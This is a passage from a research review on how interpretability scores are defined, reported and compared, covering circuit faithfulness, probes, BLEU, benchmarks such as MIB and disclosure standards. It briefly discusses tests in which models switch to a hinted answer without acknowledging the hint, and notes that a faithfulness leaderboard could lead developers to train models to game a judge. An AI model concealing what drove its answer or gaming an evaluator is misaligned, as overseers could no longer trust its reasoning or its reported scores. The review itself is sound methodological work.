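| The score agrees with an independent measure | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| The score does not simply track topic, style or length | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| The score predicts an outside outcome | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| The study isolates the construct from other influences | 0 | 14 | 3 |

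Most of the papers showed that their score was stable, but none fully showed that it measured the intended concept rather than, say, the topic of the text. Two papers that both measure "bias" could therefore be measuring different mixtures of bias, topic and style, and their results would only seem to add up. (Li and colleagues call this a jangle fallacy, but it is a jingle.)

The table shows that evidence is missing, which is a weaker finding than a conflict between any two scores. The coding also covers only what the papers reported. Li and colleagues recommend that future studies have independent raters code each paper twice.

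Their demonstration shows how hard the missing test can be. They built a score for gratitude in online comments and found that features meant to represent topic explained 78% of its variance. But they derived those features from word frequencies, and the highest-scoring comments included "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!", so the topic features may have included the words that express gratitude.

### What if each paper is consistent?

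Comparisons within a paper are valid even if other papers use different formulas, as long as the paper scores both methods by the same formula on the same model. Likewise, each of DeepSeek-R1's three faithfulness rates can be correct by its own definition.

However, researchers usually want their conclusions to hold more widely. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) argue in *The worst of both worlds* that claims in psychology and machine learning imply that a result applies beyond the original data and implementation, yet are often hard to refute because papers leave important parts of the procedure unspecified. If a paper concludes that one method is "more faithful" without tying the claim to a formula, its supporters can count a similar result under another formula as confirmation and dismiss a contrary result because it used a different metric.

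The choice of formula can also change a paper's conclusion, even if the paper uses the same formula throughout. Shymanski and colleagues scored the same test answers in two ways, by the error in years and by a bonus that fell by a quarter for each year of error and reached zero at four. People who got useful explanations earned significantly larger bonuses than people who got none (p = 0.04), but their errors were not significantly smaller (p = 0.07).

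### What can still be combined

Hanfstingl and colleagues argue that current reviews and meta-analyses fail to detect jingle fallacies, and suggest organizing studies by their specifications. For interpretability scores, that means filling in the six-item table for every paper before calculating anything. The best option then depends on what has been published for each paper.

If the models and code are public, an analyst can recompute all the scores with one formula. In the invented example, this would give six scores near 88, or six near 61, and the size effect would disappear. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) did something similar with data from people, fitting the same type of regression in each of its studies before pooling the results. Recomputing excludes studies whose models or data are not public, and these may differ systematically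 from the rest. It also takes the most work, and any flaw in the chosen formula affects all the results.

**Scores can be converted from published parts.** The same paper measured trust in AI on a 0–100 scale in one study and a 7-point scale in another, so it rescaled the second to 0–100. A rating of 4 becomes (4 − 1) / 6 × 100 = 50. Standard errors need converting too. In the earlier loss-recovered example, changing the reference point for the residual stream multiplied the unrecovered share by 2.98, which lowered the score from 98.8% to 96.5%. If the losses used for the conversion are exact, the same factor turns a standard error of 0.1 points into about 0.3.

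Scores can't be converted when a paper omits the numbers needed for the conversion, so those papers have to be left out. An average conversion factor is a poor substitute for the missing numbers. When Guo and colleagues compared two estimates of the effect of switching off a sparse autoencoder unit, one overstated the other by a median factor of 7.5 to 11.0, even among units where both had the same sign. For the other units, no positive factor could convert one estimate into the other. Rescaling two questionnaires to the same range also doesn't make their answers mean the same thing.

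An analyst can **compare rankings within papers**, recording only which method did better by each paper's own formula. If method A beats method B in five of six papers, the evidence is weak, because six coin tosses give at least five heads 11% of the time. With individual measurements, an analyst can do better with *Cliff's delta*, which is the chance that a random score from one group is higher than a random score from the other, minus the chance that it is lower. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents interpretability tools to non-experts, uses Cliff's delta for four measures of user experience whose scales have no common unit.

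Rankings don't show how large each difference was in the original units. They also can't show whether larger models score higher if each paper tests only one size. Combining rankings works only if the formulas rank methods the same way, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't always do so. Lan and colleagues note that even switching from logits to probabilities can change which of a model's components seem most important.

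A meta-analysis can **treat the formula as a moderator** and estimate a separate mean for each formula, 88 and 61 in the invented example, instead of one overall mean of 74.5. This requires several studies per formula. It also can't separate the formula's effect from that of another characteristic that always goes with it. If every large model is scored with the first formula and every small model with the second, a formula effect of 27 with no size effect fits the data as well as a formula effect of 40 with a size effect of −13. A simple moderator also assumes that the formula shifts every score by the same amount, but the two explained-variance formulas differ by a factor that changes from layer to layer.

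**Results can be summarized by direction without averaging.** Hanfstingl and colleagues recommend the *harvest plot*, a chart that groups studies by what they found and shows the quality and design of each. It can include studies that published no standard error or even no effect size, and gaps in the chart show which combinations of methods nobody has tried. *Position*, an audit of causal claims in interpretability, similarly codes ten papers on four dimensions instead of pooling their scores. Such summaries omit effect sizes and any measure of the combined uncertainty. If the choice of formula can reverse a result, papers may all agree on the direction only because they chose the same formula.

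## Reporting a score so that others can compare it

People who combine scores from several papers often have to leave some out because one detail is missing, such as the loss under mean ablation or the version of a library. Whoever computed the score usually had that detail and could have published it in half a page.

### What to write down

Nine items are enough to report most scores. They cover the six items of the specification and add a name, the rule for choosing layers and thresholds, the uncertainty, and the code version.

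| Item | What to write | Mismatch it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified name | The usual word plus the variant, such as "mean-ablation faithfulness" | Treating three kinds of "effective rank" as one |
| Formula and direction | The full formula, which direction is better, and the values for a perfect and a useless result | Reading a good sufficiency of 0.05 as a bad one |
| Object | The model, layer and component, and whether the score describes an explanation, a model or the data | Comparing a variable's value to any model with one model's reliance on it |
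| Intervention and reference point | What the researcher changed, where, and what replaced it | Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation |
| Data and exclusions | The source, wording and number of inputs, and how many cases the researcher dropped and why | Comparing scores with and without a few extreme tokens |
| Selection | How the researcher chose the layer, token or threshold, and on which data | Comparing a probe's best layer with a layer fixed in advance |
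| Order of averaging | Whether division comes before or after averaging | Comparing pooled with per-sample explained variance |
| Uncertainty | A standard error or interval, and the unit it treats as independent | Taking a chance difference for a real one |
| Code version | The library, its version and any changed settings | Comparing scores from before and after a library corrected its formula |

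The name needs a qualifier because the common words are each used for many different metrics. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed a metric for explanations or a variant of one. They counted more than 400 metrics, many of which differed only in settings or data, and sorted them into 41 groups. Inventing a new word for each variant would give similar metrics unrelated names, so it is better to keep the familiar word and add a qualifier. Dembinsky and colleagues also found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. Authors can partly make up for this by reporting the score of a random explanation.

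The data item should include the exact wording of the inputs. In one test, Rai and colleagues used a circuit found on indirect-object sentences that name the answer before the other person. It scored −0.12 on sentences with that order and 0.20 on sentences with the reverse order. Exclusions are just as important to report. Young gave 12 models 498 questions with five kinds of hint, for up to 29,880 runs, but his faithfulness rates cover only the 10,276 runs in which a model switched to the hinted answer. A reader who took one of those rates, 82.6%, as a share of all runs would badly misread it.

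An interval also depends on what counts as one independent observation. Young's intervals treat all 10,276 cases as independent, although they come from only 498 questions, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Resampling whole questions would account for this.

A complete list doesn't make a score good. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop guidelines for checking interpretability studies, but they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

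### Publishing numerators and denominators

Most of these scores are ratios, which discard information. A reader can compute both the 87% ratio and the 0.46 gap from logit differences of 3.10 and 3.56, but can't compute the gap from the ratio alone. If the empty circuit's value is also reported, the reader can compute the normalized ratio too. Publishing these values is therefore more useful than choosing the best formula, because readers can apply whichever formula they prefer.

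Averages of the parts are sometimes too coarse. In the earlier example with two prompts, readers can use them to calculate the ratio of means (89%) but not the mean of ratios (138%). Readers can calculate both from a file that lists the model's and the circuit's logit difference for every prompt. They can also use it to calculate a standard error, compare two circuits prompt by prompt, or drop the kinds of prompt that another paper didn't use. For 1,000 prompts, the file would hold 2,000 numbers. If the prompts are confidential, authors can publish the numbers without the text.

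The file should contain unrounded values. Gupte and colleagues give losses to three decimals for their attention-output autoencoder. The loss recovered calculated from these is 0.037 / 0.042 = 88%, but the published score is 86.2%. If the losses were rounded to two decimals, the same calculation would give 80%.

Some scores have no single numerator and denominator, so a paper can instead report the data used to compute them. For effective dimension, the list of eigenvalues is enough to compute all eight scores in the earlier table. For a probe, each test example's label and probe score are enough to compute AUROC or the accuracy at any threshold.

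### A card for new metrics

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a standard form for metrics in explainable AI (XAI). The paper first reviews eleven surveys of such metrics from 2021 to 2025. Its main evidence on shared names comes from one of these surveys, *Evaluating the necessity of the multiple metrics for assessing explainable AI* (2024), which covers close to a hundred metrics. That survey found several papers that used the same name for different operationalizations, and others that used different names for the same property. Gipiškis and Kurasova don't estimate how many names have this problem.

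They identify five recurring problems across the surveys:

1. Papers introduce metrics without declaring which property they are meant to measure.
2. Papers report results without the context in which they are valid.
3. Few papers that propose a metric test how sensitive or stable it is.
4. Researchers rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.
5. Many metrics have no published code.

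The XAI Evaluation Card is a proposed form with twelve fields to accompany any paper that introduces a metric. The proposal includes a completed card for the *deletion* score, which *RISE* (2018) introduced for images. To compute the score, a researcher removes pixels in order of importance, plots the model's probability for the class, and takes the area under the curve.

| Field | Entry for the deletion score, shortened |
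|---|---|
| Metric name | Deletion area under the curve |
| Target property | Faithfulness, or fidelity |
| Grounding level | A computed proxy, without human participants |
| Evaluation context | Attributions for single outputs, on images or text |
| Assumptions | Masking important features hurts the model, and the replacement value is meaningful |
| Implementation available | Yes, with a link |
| Validation evidence | Very sensitive to the replacement value, and requires many runs of the model |
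| Gaming risk | An explanation can pick features whose removal makes the input look unnatural |
| Known failure cases | Highly correlated features |
| Relationship to other metrics | Similar to comprehensiveness, and may disagree with faithfulness correlation |
| Disagreement handling | Prefer it to insertion when the aim is to find features the model needs |
| Limitations | May measure the model's robustness to missing data, so other tests should accompany it |

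The card has no field for the formula or its direction, which makes the scores in the worked card hard to interpret. According to *RISE*, a good explanation makes the probability drop sharply, so a smaller area is better. But the card's entry on gaming describes an explanation that gets a "high" score by making the model's confidence collapse, which would make the area small. The entry on failure cases is also reversed. It calls the score "artificially low" when the model can rely on a redundant feature, but the model's confidence would then stay up and the area would be large. Perhaps Gipiškis and Kurasova had a flipped version of the score in mind, but a reader can't tell from the card.

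The card also describes a metric rather than a reported result. It lists zeros, averages and blurring as possible replacement values and correctly states that the choice matters, but it has no field for the value a researcher used. Two papers could therefore attach the same card and report numbers that can't be compared. The card doesn't have fields for the order of averaging, exclusions, uncertainty or code version either.

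The gaps are larger for circuits and probes, which the paper doesn't discuss. To compare circuit scores, readers need the six ablation choices and the empty circuit's value. For probe scores, they need the source of the labels, the token, the train-test split, and the rules for choosing the layer and threshold. An author could fit some of this under "evaluation context", but nothing on the card reminds them to.

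The nine items, however, lack the card's fields for gaming and known failures, which apply to every use of a metric. The two forms work well together, with one card for each metric and one list for each reported result. Gipiškis and Kurasova call their card a minimal standard and accept that it doesn't settle whether one paper's "faithfulness" is the same as another's "fidelity".

### An 87% claim, before and after

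A paper might describe the indirect-object circuit like this:

> The circuit is 87% faithful.

A better version is only a little longer:

> With all other attention heads mean-ablated, the 26-head circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on indirect-object sentences (3.10 of 3.56).

A short table can hold the rest. Its entries come from Wang and colleagues, except the reference sample size and the spread across prompts, which Miller and colleagues report.

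| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Qualified name | Mean-ablation logit-difference recovery |
| Formula and direction | F(C) / F(M), where F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the model; 100% is best, because the aim is to match the model |
| Object | 26 heads of GPT-2 small at specified token positions, or 1.1% of all combinations of head and position |
| Intervention and reference point | Every other combination gets its average over sentences with three unrelated names, using about seven sentences per template; feed-forward blocks run normally |
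| Data and exclusions | Sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects; no exclusions mentioned |
| Selection | Researchers chose the heads by tracing effects back from the output, on sentences from the same templates |
| Order of averaging | Averages over sentences first, then one division |
| Parts | Model 3.56, circuit 3.10, empty circuit unknown |
| Uncertainty | Standard error unknown; in a retest, scores for the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points |
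| Code version | Easy-Transformer repository, version unknown |

The table shows, as the sentence alone does not, that Wang and colleagues left the feed-forward blocks intact. They found that GPT-2 can't do the task when they remove all of those blocks after the first layer, so the 26 heads' score of 87% depends on components outside the circuit. A score for a circuit that has to include its feed-forward blocks describes a different kind of object.

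The "unknown" entries are useful too, since they show which conversions a reader can't make, such as from this score to the normalized ratio.

Even a complete table doesn't justify a causal claim, such as the claim that the model uses these heads to do the task. *Position* proposes that authors who make such claims should list the assumptions behind them, test at least one, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. For this circuit, the list would include the assumption that ablation doesn't activate parallel pathways, which is worth testing because GPT-2 has backup heads.

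In the audit behind this proposal, one coder searched ten papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions. A larger audit reports the same for 30 papers, but its coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they would probably have missed such a section.

### Minimum entries for other scores

When space is short, one line is enough to report the choices that most often make a score incomparable. The numbers in the first two entries are invented. The third entry is for the tool-calling probe, and the fourth is for Young's hint test.

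| Score | Minimum entry |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Permutation importance of blood test A in one trained model: squared error on 1,000 new patients rises from 0.40 to 0.52 (50 shuffles, standard error 0.01) |
| Effective dimension | Participation ratio of covariance eigenvalues: 32, for the last token in layer 12, from 1,000 sentences and all 4,096 units, centred but not rescaled, no correction for sample size |
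| Probe accuracy | Balanced accuracy: 96.91% (2 of 2 unsafe and 2,400 of 2,558 safe responses), linear probe on the last prompt token, threshold 0.5, best of all layers, labels from three language-model judges, split by family of requests |
| Reasoning faithfulness | Hint given as a reason: 53.9% of 2,034 switches to a professor's supposed answer, 12 models pooled, judged by Claude Sonnet 4, no correction for chance switches |

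### When to report a range

A confidence interval covers only the variation included in its calculation. Young's 95% intervals are each less than two points wide (81.9% to 83.3% for the pipeline and 68.8% to 70.6% for Sonnet), but the two rates are 12.9 points apart. He recommends using at least two judges and reporting a range, such as "69.7%–82.6% depending on classifier stringency".

Reporting the range is better than reporting either number alone, but each end should be labeled with what it measures. The pipeline mostly checks for a mention of the hint, while Sonnet mostly checks for dependence on it, so a reader who cares about dependence has no reason to average the two numbers.

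Reporting a range makes most sense when several specifications fit the same construct, the author has no good reason to prefer one, and the choice could affect the conclusion. Statisticians call running an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices *multiverse analysis*. *IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes using one to summarize the estimates, for instance by the smallest and largest, from using one to find out which choices change them. The second use is usually more helpful for comparing papers. For Zhang and colleagues' retest of the indirect-object circuit, "between 0.64 and 0.96" is accurate but doesn't show that the gap comes from the choice between mean and resampled values.

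#### Choosing the set

The number of possible specifications grows quickly with the number of choices and options. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) point out in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that five choices with two options each make 32 combinations. If one option is better justified for each choice, only one combination, or about 3%, is fully justified. With three options per choice, the share is about 0.4%.

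One of their examples is a study of teenagers' well-being that used more than 15,000 measures, each made from one or more questionnaire items. They estimate a reliability of about 0.80 for one full questionnaire, but only about 0.14 for a single item from it. Adding thousands of weak measures makes an analysis look thorough but obscures the good ones.

They recommend sorting the choices first. If the options are equivalent, any of them will do, and a range shows how much the arbitrary choice matters. If one is better, or if they measure different effects, they don't belong in the same range. If nobody knows, the author can include them all but should call the analysis exploratory. Applied to the indirect-object circuit, this removes most of the set:

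| Choice | Options | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Component type | Nodes, edges | Edges, because the circuit's definition lists edges |
| Token positions | All, specified | Specified, because the definition lists positions |
| Replacement values | Zeros, means over few sentences, means over many, resampled | Report zeros separately, because they make the circuit do a larger task; drop the less precise means; keep the other two |
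| Averaging | Ratio of means, mean of ratios | Ratio of means, because small denominators distort the other |

Combining all the options gives 2 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 32 scores. After sorting, the range has two scores, plus a separate result for zeros.

Such pruning can change a conclusion. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examines three well-known multiverse analyses and keeps only the specifications that fit causal assumptions someone would defend. One result still looked fragile, another's instability turned out to come from unjustified specifications, and the pruning reversed the verdict that the third was fragile. But pruning also lets authors remove results they dislike, so they should write down their reasons before they see the scores.

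#### What it costs

Sometimes the cost is trivial. Young paid $48.99 to have Sonnet judge all 10,276 texts, or about half a cent each. The cost rises when every specification needs its own training run or a slow search. Readers also have more to work through. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies the method to a text-analysis study with 960 combinations and needs six large charts to show them all.

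Researchers can reduce the number of runs by starting from one specification and changing one choice at a time. For the circuit, that would take 7 runs instead of 32. However, this approach misses choices that matter only in combination. For example, if it started from a test of nodes at all positions, it would never test edges at specified positions, the combination that worried Miller and colleagues most.

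*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that AI analysts given the same data and hypothesis reached conclusions as varied as those of human teams in earlier studies, at a fraction of the cost. This also makes it easier to run many analyses and publish only the most favourable, so the paper recommends disclosing the exact prompts along with the code and data. For interpretability scores, authors should also publish a file with every score they computed and its specification, so that readers can find the version they need.

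## Getting a common standard adopted

A reporting form helps readers compare papers only if most authors fill it in, and individual authors have little reason to adopt it first. Research fields have tried shared code, shared benchmarks, disclosure rules and public review to get everyone to compute or describe a metric the same way. The evidence is strongest for shared code.

### Shared code

Researchers score translation programs with *BLEU*, which measures how many of a program's words and short phrases also occur in a human translation, the *reference*. *TensorBLEU* (2025) gives the formula as

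BLEU = BP × exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of the program's n-word sequences that match the reference, usually for n from 1 to 4. The weights wₙ are usually equal, and BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Papers report the result multiplied by 100.

Everyone used this formula, but they split the text into words differently. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) prepared one system's German-to-English translations in three common ways, and the scores ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. Ignoring capitalization raised the highest score to 34.2. On English to Finnish, adding a second reference translation raised the same system's score from 22.04 to 25.25. Many papers reported improvements smaller than these differences.

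Readers often couldn't correct for the settings because papers didn't state them. Post tried to identify the settings behind seven well-cited papers and remained unsure about four. Even the name of a test set could be ambiguous. Many researchers didn't know that the 2014 English-to-German set has two versions, one with 2,737 sentences and another with 3,004.

Post released SacreBLEU, a program that makes most of these choices for the user. It downloads the test set and references, splits the text by its own rules, and prints a line that authors can paste into their papers.

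In Post's example, the line starts with "BLEU" and then lists seven items, joined by plus signs:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c.mixed | Capital letters count |
| l.en-de | English to German |
| #.1 | One reference |
| s.exp | The method for handling phrase lengths with no matches |
| t.wmt14 | The 2014 test set, in the shorter version |
| tok.13a | The rule for splitting text into words |
| v.1.2.10 | The program's version |

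Research on parsing, in which programs work out the grammatical structure of sentences, offers a precedent. According to Post, parsing researchers had compared scores safely for almost thirty years because they shared one scoring program. Its settings file specified details such as whether punctuation counts.

SacreBLEU seems to have been widely adopted. *TensorBLEU* calls it the gold standard for published scores, though that is one paper's judgement rather than a count of users.

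A shared program can still give two scores for the same output if users change its settings. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) applies SacreBLEU to *glosses*, which are written labels for signs. Many glosses end in an asterisk, which the program treats as a separate word by default. In the paper's example, this turns seven glosses into 11 words, and the asterisks add easy matches. The output scores 25.61 by default and 10.18 if the program leaves the glosses whole, as the paper recommends. Readers can see from the printed line which setting produced the score.

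A field can also have too many shared programs. *ROUGE*, the usual score for automatic summaries, measures overlap with a human-written summary. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for programs that write about cited papers, reports that switching from one ROUGE package to another raised scores by about 3 points, which a reader could easily credit to a better model. Unlike the first package, the second reduces words to their stems by default, so "models" matches "modelling".

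When SAEBench corrected its explained-variance formula, everyone who upgraded got the correction. If each paper had printed the formula and version it used, readers could also have told which papers predated the correction.

### Shared benchmarks

Researchers who share a scoring program can still choose their own models, prompts and ablations. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, fixes these too. Each test prompt comes with an altered prompt that supplies the replacement activations. Researchers develop their methods on public data, then upload their circuits to be scored on private prompts. For the indirect-object task, the private prompts contain names and objects that don't appear in the public test or training data. The results go on two public leaderboards, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

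The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a *shared task*, a competition in which every team works on the same problem. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that four teams entered ten methods. MIB scores circuits with two metrics, CPR (higher is better) and CMD (lower is better). The entry with the strongest CPR results averaged the estimates of four circuit-finding methods. An entry with especially strong CMD results removed connections whose estimated effects changed sign across samples.

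| Task and model | CPR, averaging | CPR, filtering | CMD, averaging | CMD, filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Averaging does better than filtering on CPR in all three rows, and filtering does better on CMD in two of them, though by only 0.01 each time. The averaging entry has scores for only these three of the benchmark's 11 combinations of task and model, while the filtering entry has scores for nine. Comparing the two entries' average scores would therefore mean comparing different sets of tasks, even on a standard benchmark.

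Adoption of MIB looks partial, though nobody appears to have counted the papers that use it. Edin, Christensen and colleagues report MIB's two scores, CPR and CMD, for their circuit-finding method, and Lan and colleagues recommend testing on MIB. But among the 2026 circuit studies discussed earlier, Geng and colleagues rely mainly on KL divergence, and Zhang and colleagues use the normalized ratio. Both groups have a good reason, since they study individual circuits and MIB's scores rate methods for finding circuits.

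### Disclosure rules

A field can instead let researchers choose their own metrics and ask them to describe what they did. Biologists did this with *microarrays*, which measure the activity of many genes at once. The MIAME standard of 2001 lists the minimum information others need to interpret, reproduce and compare a microarray experiment. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME as a precedent for interpretability but give no figures on compliance, so it is stronger evidence that a field can agree on a list than that researchers will follow one.

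Figures from AI research are discouraging. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. Their system covers tests of AI models in general, unlike the card for explanation metrics. They looked for a few basic settings, such as maximum answer length and temperature (randomness).

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations of model, benchmark and metric that lack at least one basic setting | 96.5% of 50,461 |
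| Typical (median) share of a 28-field form that is complete for a benchmark | 10.7% |
| Basic settings present when developers report on their own models | 0.0% |
| Basic settings present when outsiders report on the same models and benchmarks | 16.6% |
| Groups of results from several organizations that differ by more than the 5% threshold | 51.9% of 181 |

Some of the missing settings may be in the original papers, because the collection draws partly on leaderboards and converted files. The comparison between organizations also ignores sampling error, so chance could explain some of the differences. Interpretability scores need other details, such as the replacement values in an ablation, so the 96.5% can't be applied to them. Still, a gap this large suggests that asking authors to disclose more won't achieve much alone.

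Reuel and colleagues say researchers have rarely adopted forms that they must complete by hand because of the work involved. The Evaluation Cards system therefore fills in what it can from existing records and shows readers what is missing. It gives no grades and sets no pass mark. It is not yet clear whether researchers will fill the gaps because readers can see them.

SacreBLEU has an advantage here because it can print its settings without extra work from the user. Interpretability libraries could do the same. A library for sparse autoencoders, for instance, could print its variance formula, the tokens it excluded and the values it used for ablation next to every score.

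### Continuous public review

Some mismatches appear only when somebody repeats the work. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for failed replications, criticisms and small corrections that wouldn't fill a paper. They point to a forum comment about a researcher who retested the indirect-object circuit by *causal scrubbing*, which swaps activations between inputs that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. The retest recovered only fractions of the original logit differences. People who read only the original paper would miss this.

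The platform would also host guidelines that researchers could challenge with evidence and revise at any time. To show how an audit might work, Lan and colleagues invent a paper about a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors inspect the prompts, rerun the experiments and get similar results. But the paper measures each component's importance only by its effect on the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors use the logit difference instead, several components that seemed important have almost no effect or a negative one. Disclosure wouldn't have prevented this problem, because the paper states its metric openly and the auditors still had to check whether it was the right one.

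The platform has no users yet. Checking other people's work takes time and earns little credit. Lan and colleagues hope that public reviewer profiles and credit for partial contributions will encourage people to do it, but these incentives are untested.

AI could reduce the labour of checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had AI agents check 30 interpretability projects by running their code. AI agents had produced 20 of the projects and people the other ten. Over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, largely because of errors in running the code. This rate overstates the problem, since a check counted as failed if any of three runs failed it. In one failure that concerned a metric, a project reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the original calculation had used only some of the examples.

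The agents agreed with human experts on over 80% of judgements, but on only about 45% when they couldn't run the code. The experts took 2.2 hours per project on average, which is more than most reviewers are likely to volunteer.

### The case against standardizing early

A standard metric is useful only if it measures something worth knowing. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability researchers can't take for granted that their metrics do. The field is young, and even its idea of a "feature" is open to dispute. Biologists had to discover cells before they could count them, and Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers need to rely more on looking closely at what is inside a model.

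They worry mainly about how much a single number leaves out. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four data sets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different on a graph. In their own group's work, summary statistics made a new way of training sparse autoencoders look promising until the group inspected the features. They compare some interpretability papers to "Cargo-Cult Science" because the researchers measure a metric carefully without establishing that it tracks the property they care about.

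Olah and Jermyn's argument applies more strongly to a compulsory metric than to a voluntary one, because a whole field would share the same blind spot. Their essay doesn't discuss benchmarks, however, and they don't reject quantitative work.

Summarization research shows how a metric can become entrenched. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), every paper that introduced a new summarization model at the main language-technology conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used nothing else. Most papers report the same three versions of ROUGE, a choice that had no empirical basis. A later comparison found that three other versions did better across several kinds of rating.

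Researchers also tend to optimize whatever earns them recognition. Someone could top a leaderboard for explained variance by letting an autoencoder use thousands of active units, which would defeat the autoencoder's purpose. Private test data prevents people from tuning a method to particular examples, but it doesn't fix a metric that rewards the wrong thing. Mueller and colleagues warn that methods may also improve only on the tasks that everyone studies. They deliberately chose four tasks for MIB, two that interpretability researchers had studied extensively and two that those researchers had not.

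Doing without benchmarks also has drawbacks. If a field has no agreed test, famous groups get attention for almost anything they publish, while a newcomer with an unfashionable idea has to defend every assumption. A good benchmark result can persuade others to consider the idea. A large laboratory could easily afford to replace benchmarks as ideas change, so researchers could explore freely and still compare their methods fairly.

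MIB offers some support for this. It found that the features of sparse autoencoders, a very popular tool, were no better than a model's ordinary neurons for finding variables. Such a finding is harder to dismiss when every method is tested the same way. But a benchmark can help newcomers only if it can score their ideas, and someone who discovers an unfamiliar kind of structure inside a model may have nothing to submit.

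### A required metric and full disclosure

The two sides disagree about whether a field should judge work by one metric, but neither has a reason to oppose full disclosure. Olah and Jermyn want researchers to know and trust what they are measuring, which requires both the formula and the reference point. Supporters of benchmarks need the same details to make fair comparisons. Publishing the result for every prompt would serve both sides, because readers could use the results to compute a standard score or to look for patterns lost in the average.

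Disclosure also leaves researchers free to invent metrics. It takes some time, which is a fair objection for rough early experiments, but a program that prints its own settings removes much of that work.

Lan and colleagues respond to the objection that standards are premature by proposing drafts that the community can keep revising. They fear that if the field waits, it will become too large and varied to organize. This is a good argument for starting on disclosure now, since adding an item to a disclosure form does no harm to earlier papers. It is less convincing for a required metric, because each revision makes new scores incomparable with old ones. The field also doesn't seem ready to settle on a metric, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes its standards as still evolving.

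### Which route fits which mismatch

| Mismatch | Example | Most suitable route |
|---|---|---|
| Different software or settings under one metric name | Explained variance before and after the library's correction | Shared code that prints its settings and version |
| Different prompts, models or ablations in tests of competing methods | Scores for circuit-finding methods | A shared benchmark with private test data |
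| Several defensible formulas | Sufficiency and comprehensiveness | Disclosure, with the raw values |
| Different constructs under one name | Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence | Public discussion that leads to separate names |
| Coding errors and undeclared exclusions | The correlation of 0.66 that should have been 0.72 | Review by people or AI agents who run the code |

Shared code is the easiest place to start, because a library's developers need to add the printed line only once, and every paper that uses the library can then include it.

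A benchmark takes much more work and makes sense only where researchers already agree on the aim. They don't yet agree on what makes written reasoning faithful. If someone set up a faithfulness leaderboard now, a model that mentions every hint but denies being influenced by them could come first under one judge and last under another. Developers would then train their models to score well with whichever judge the leaderboard used.
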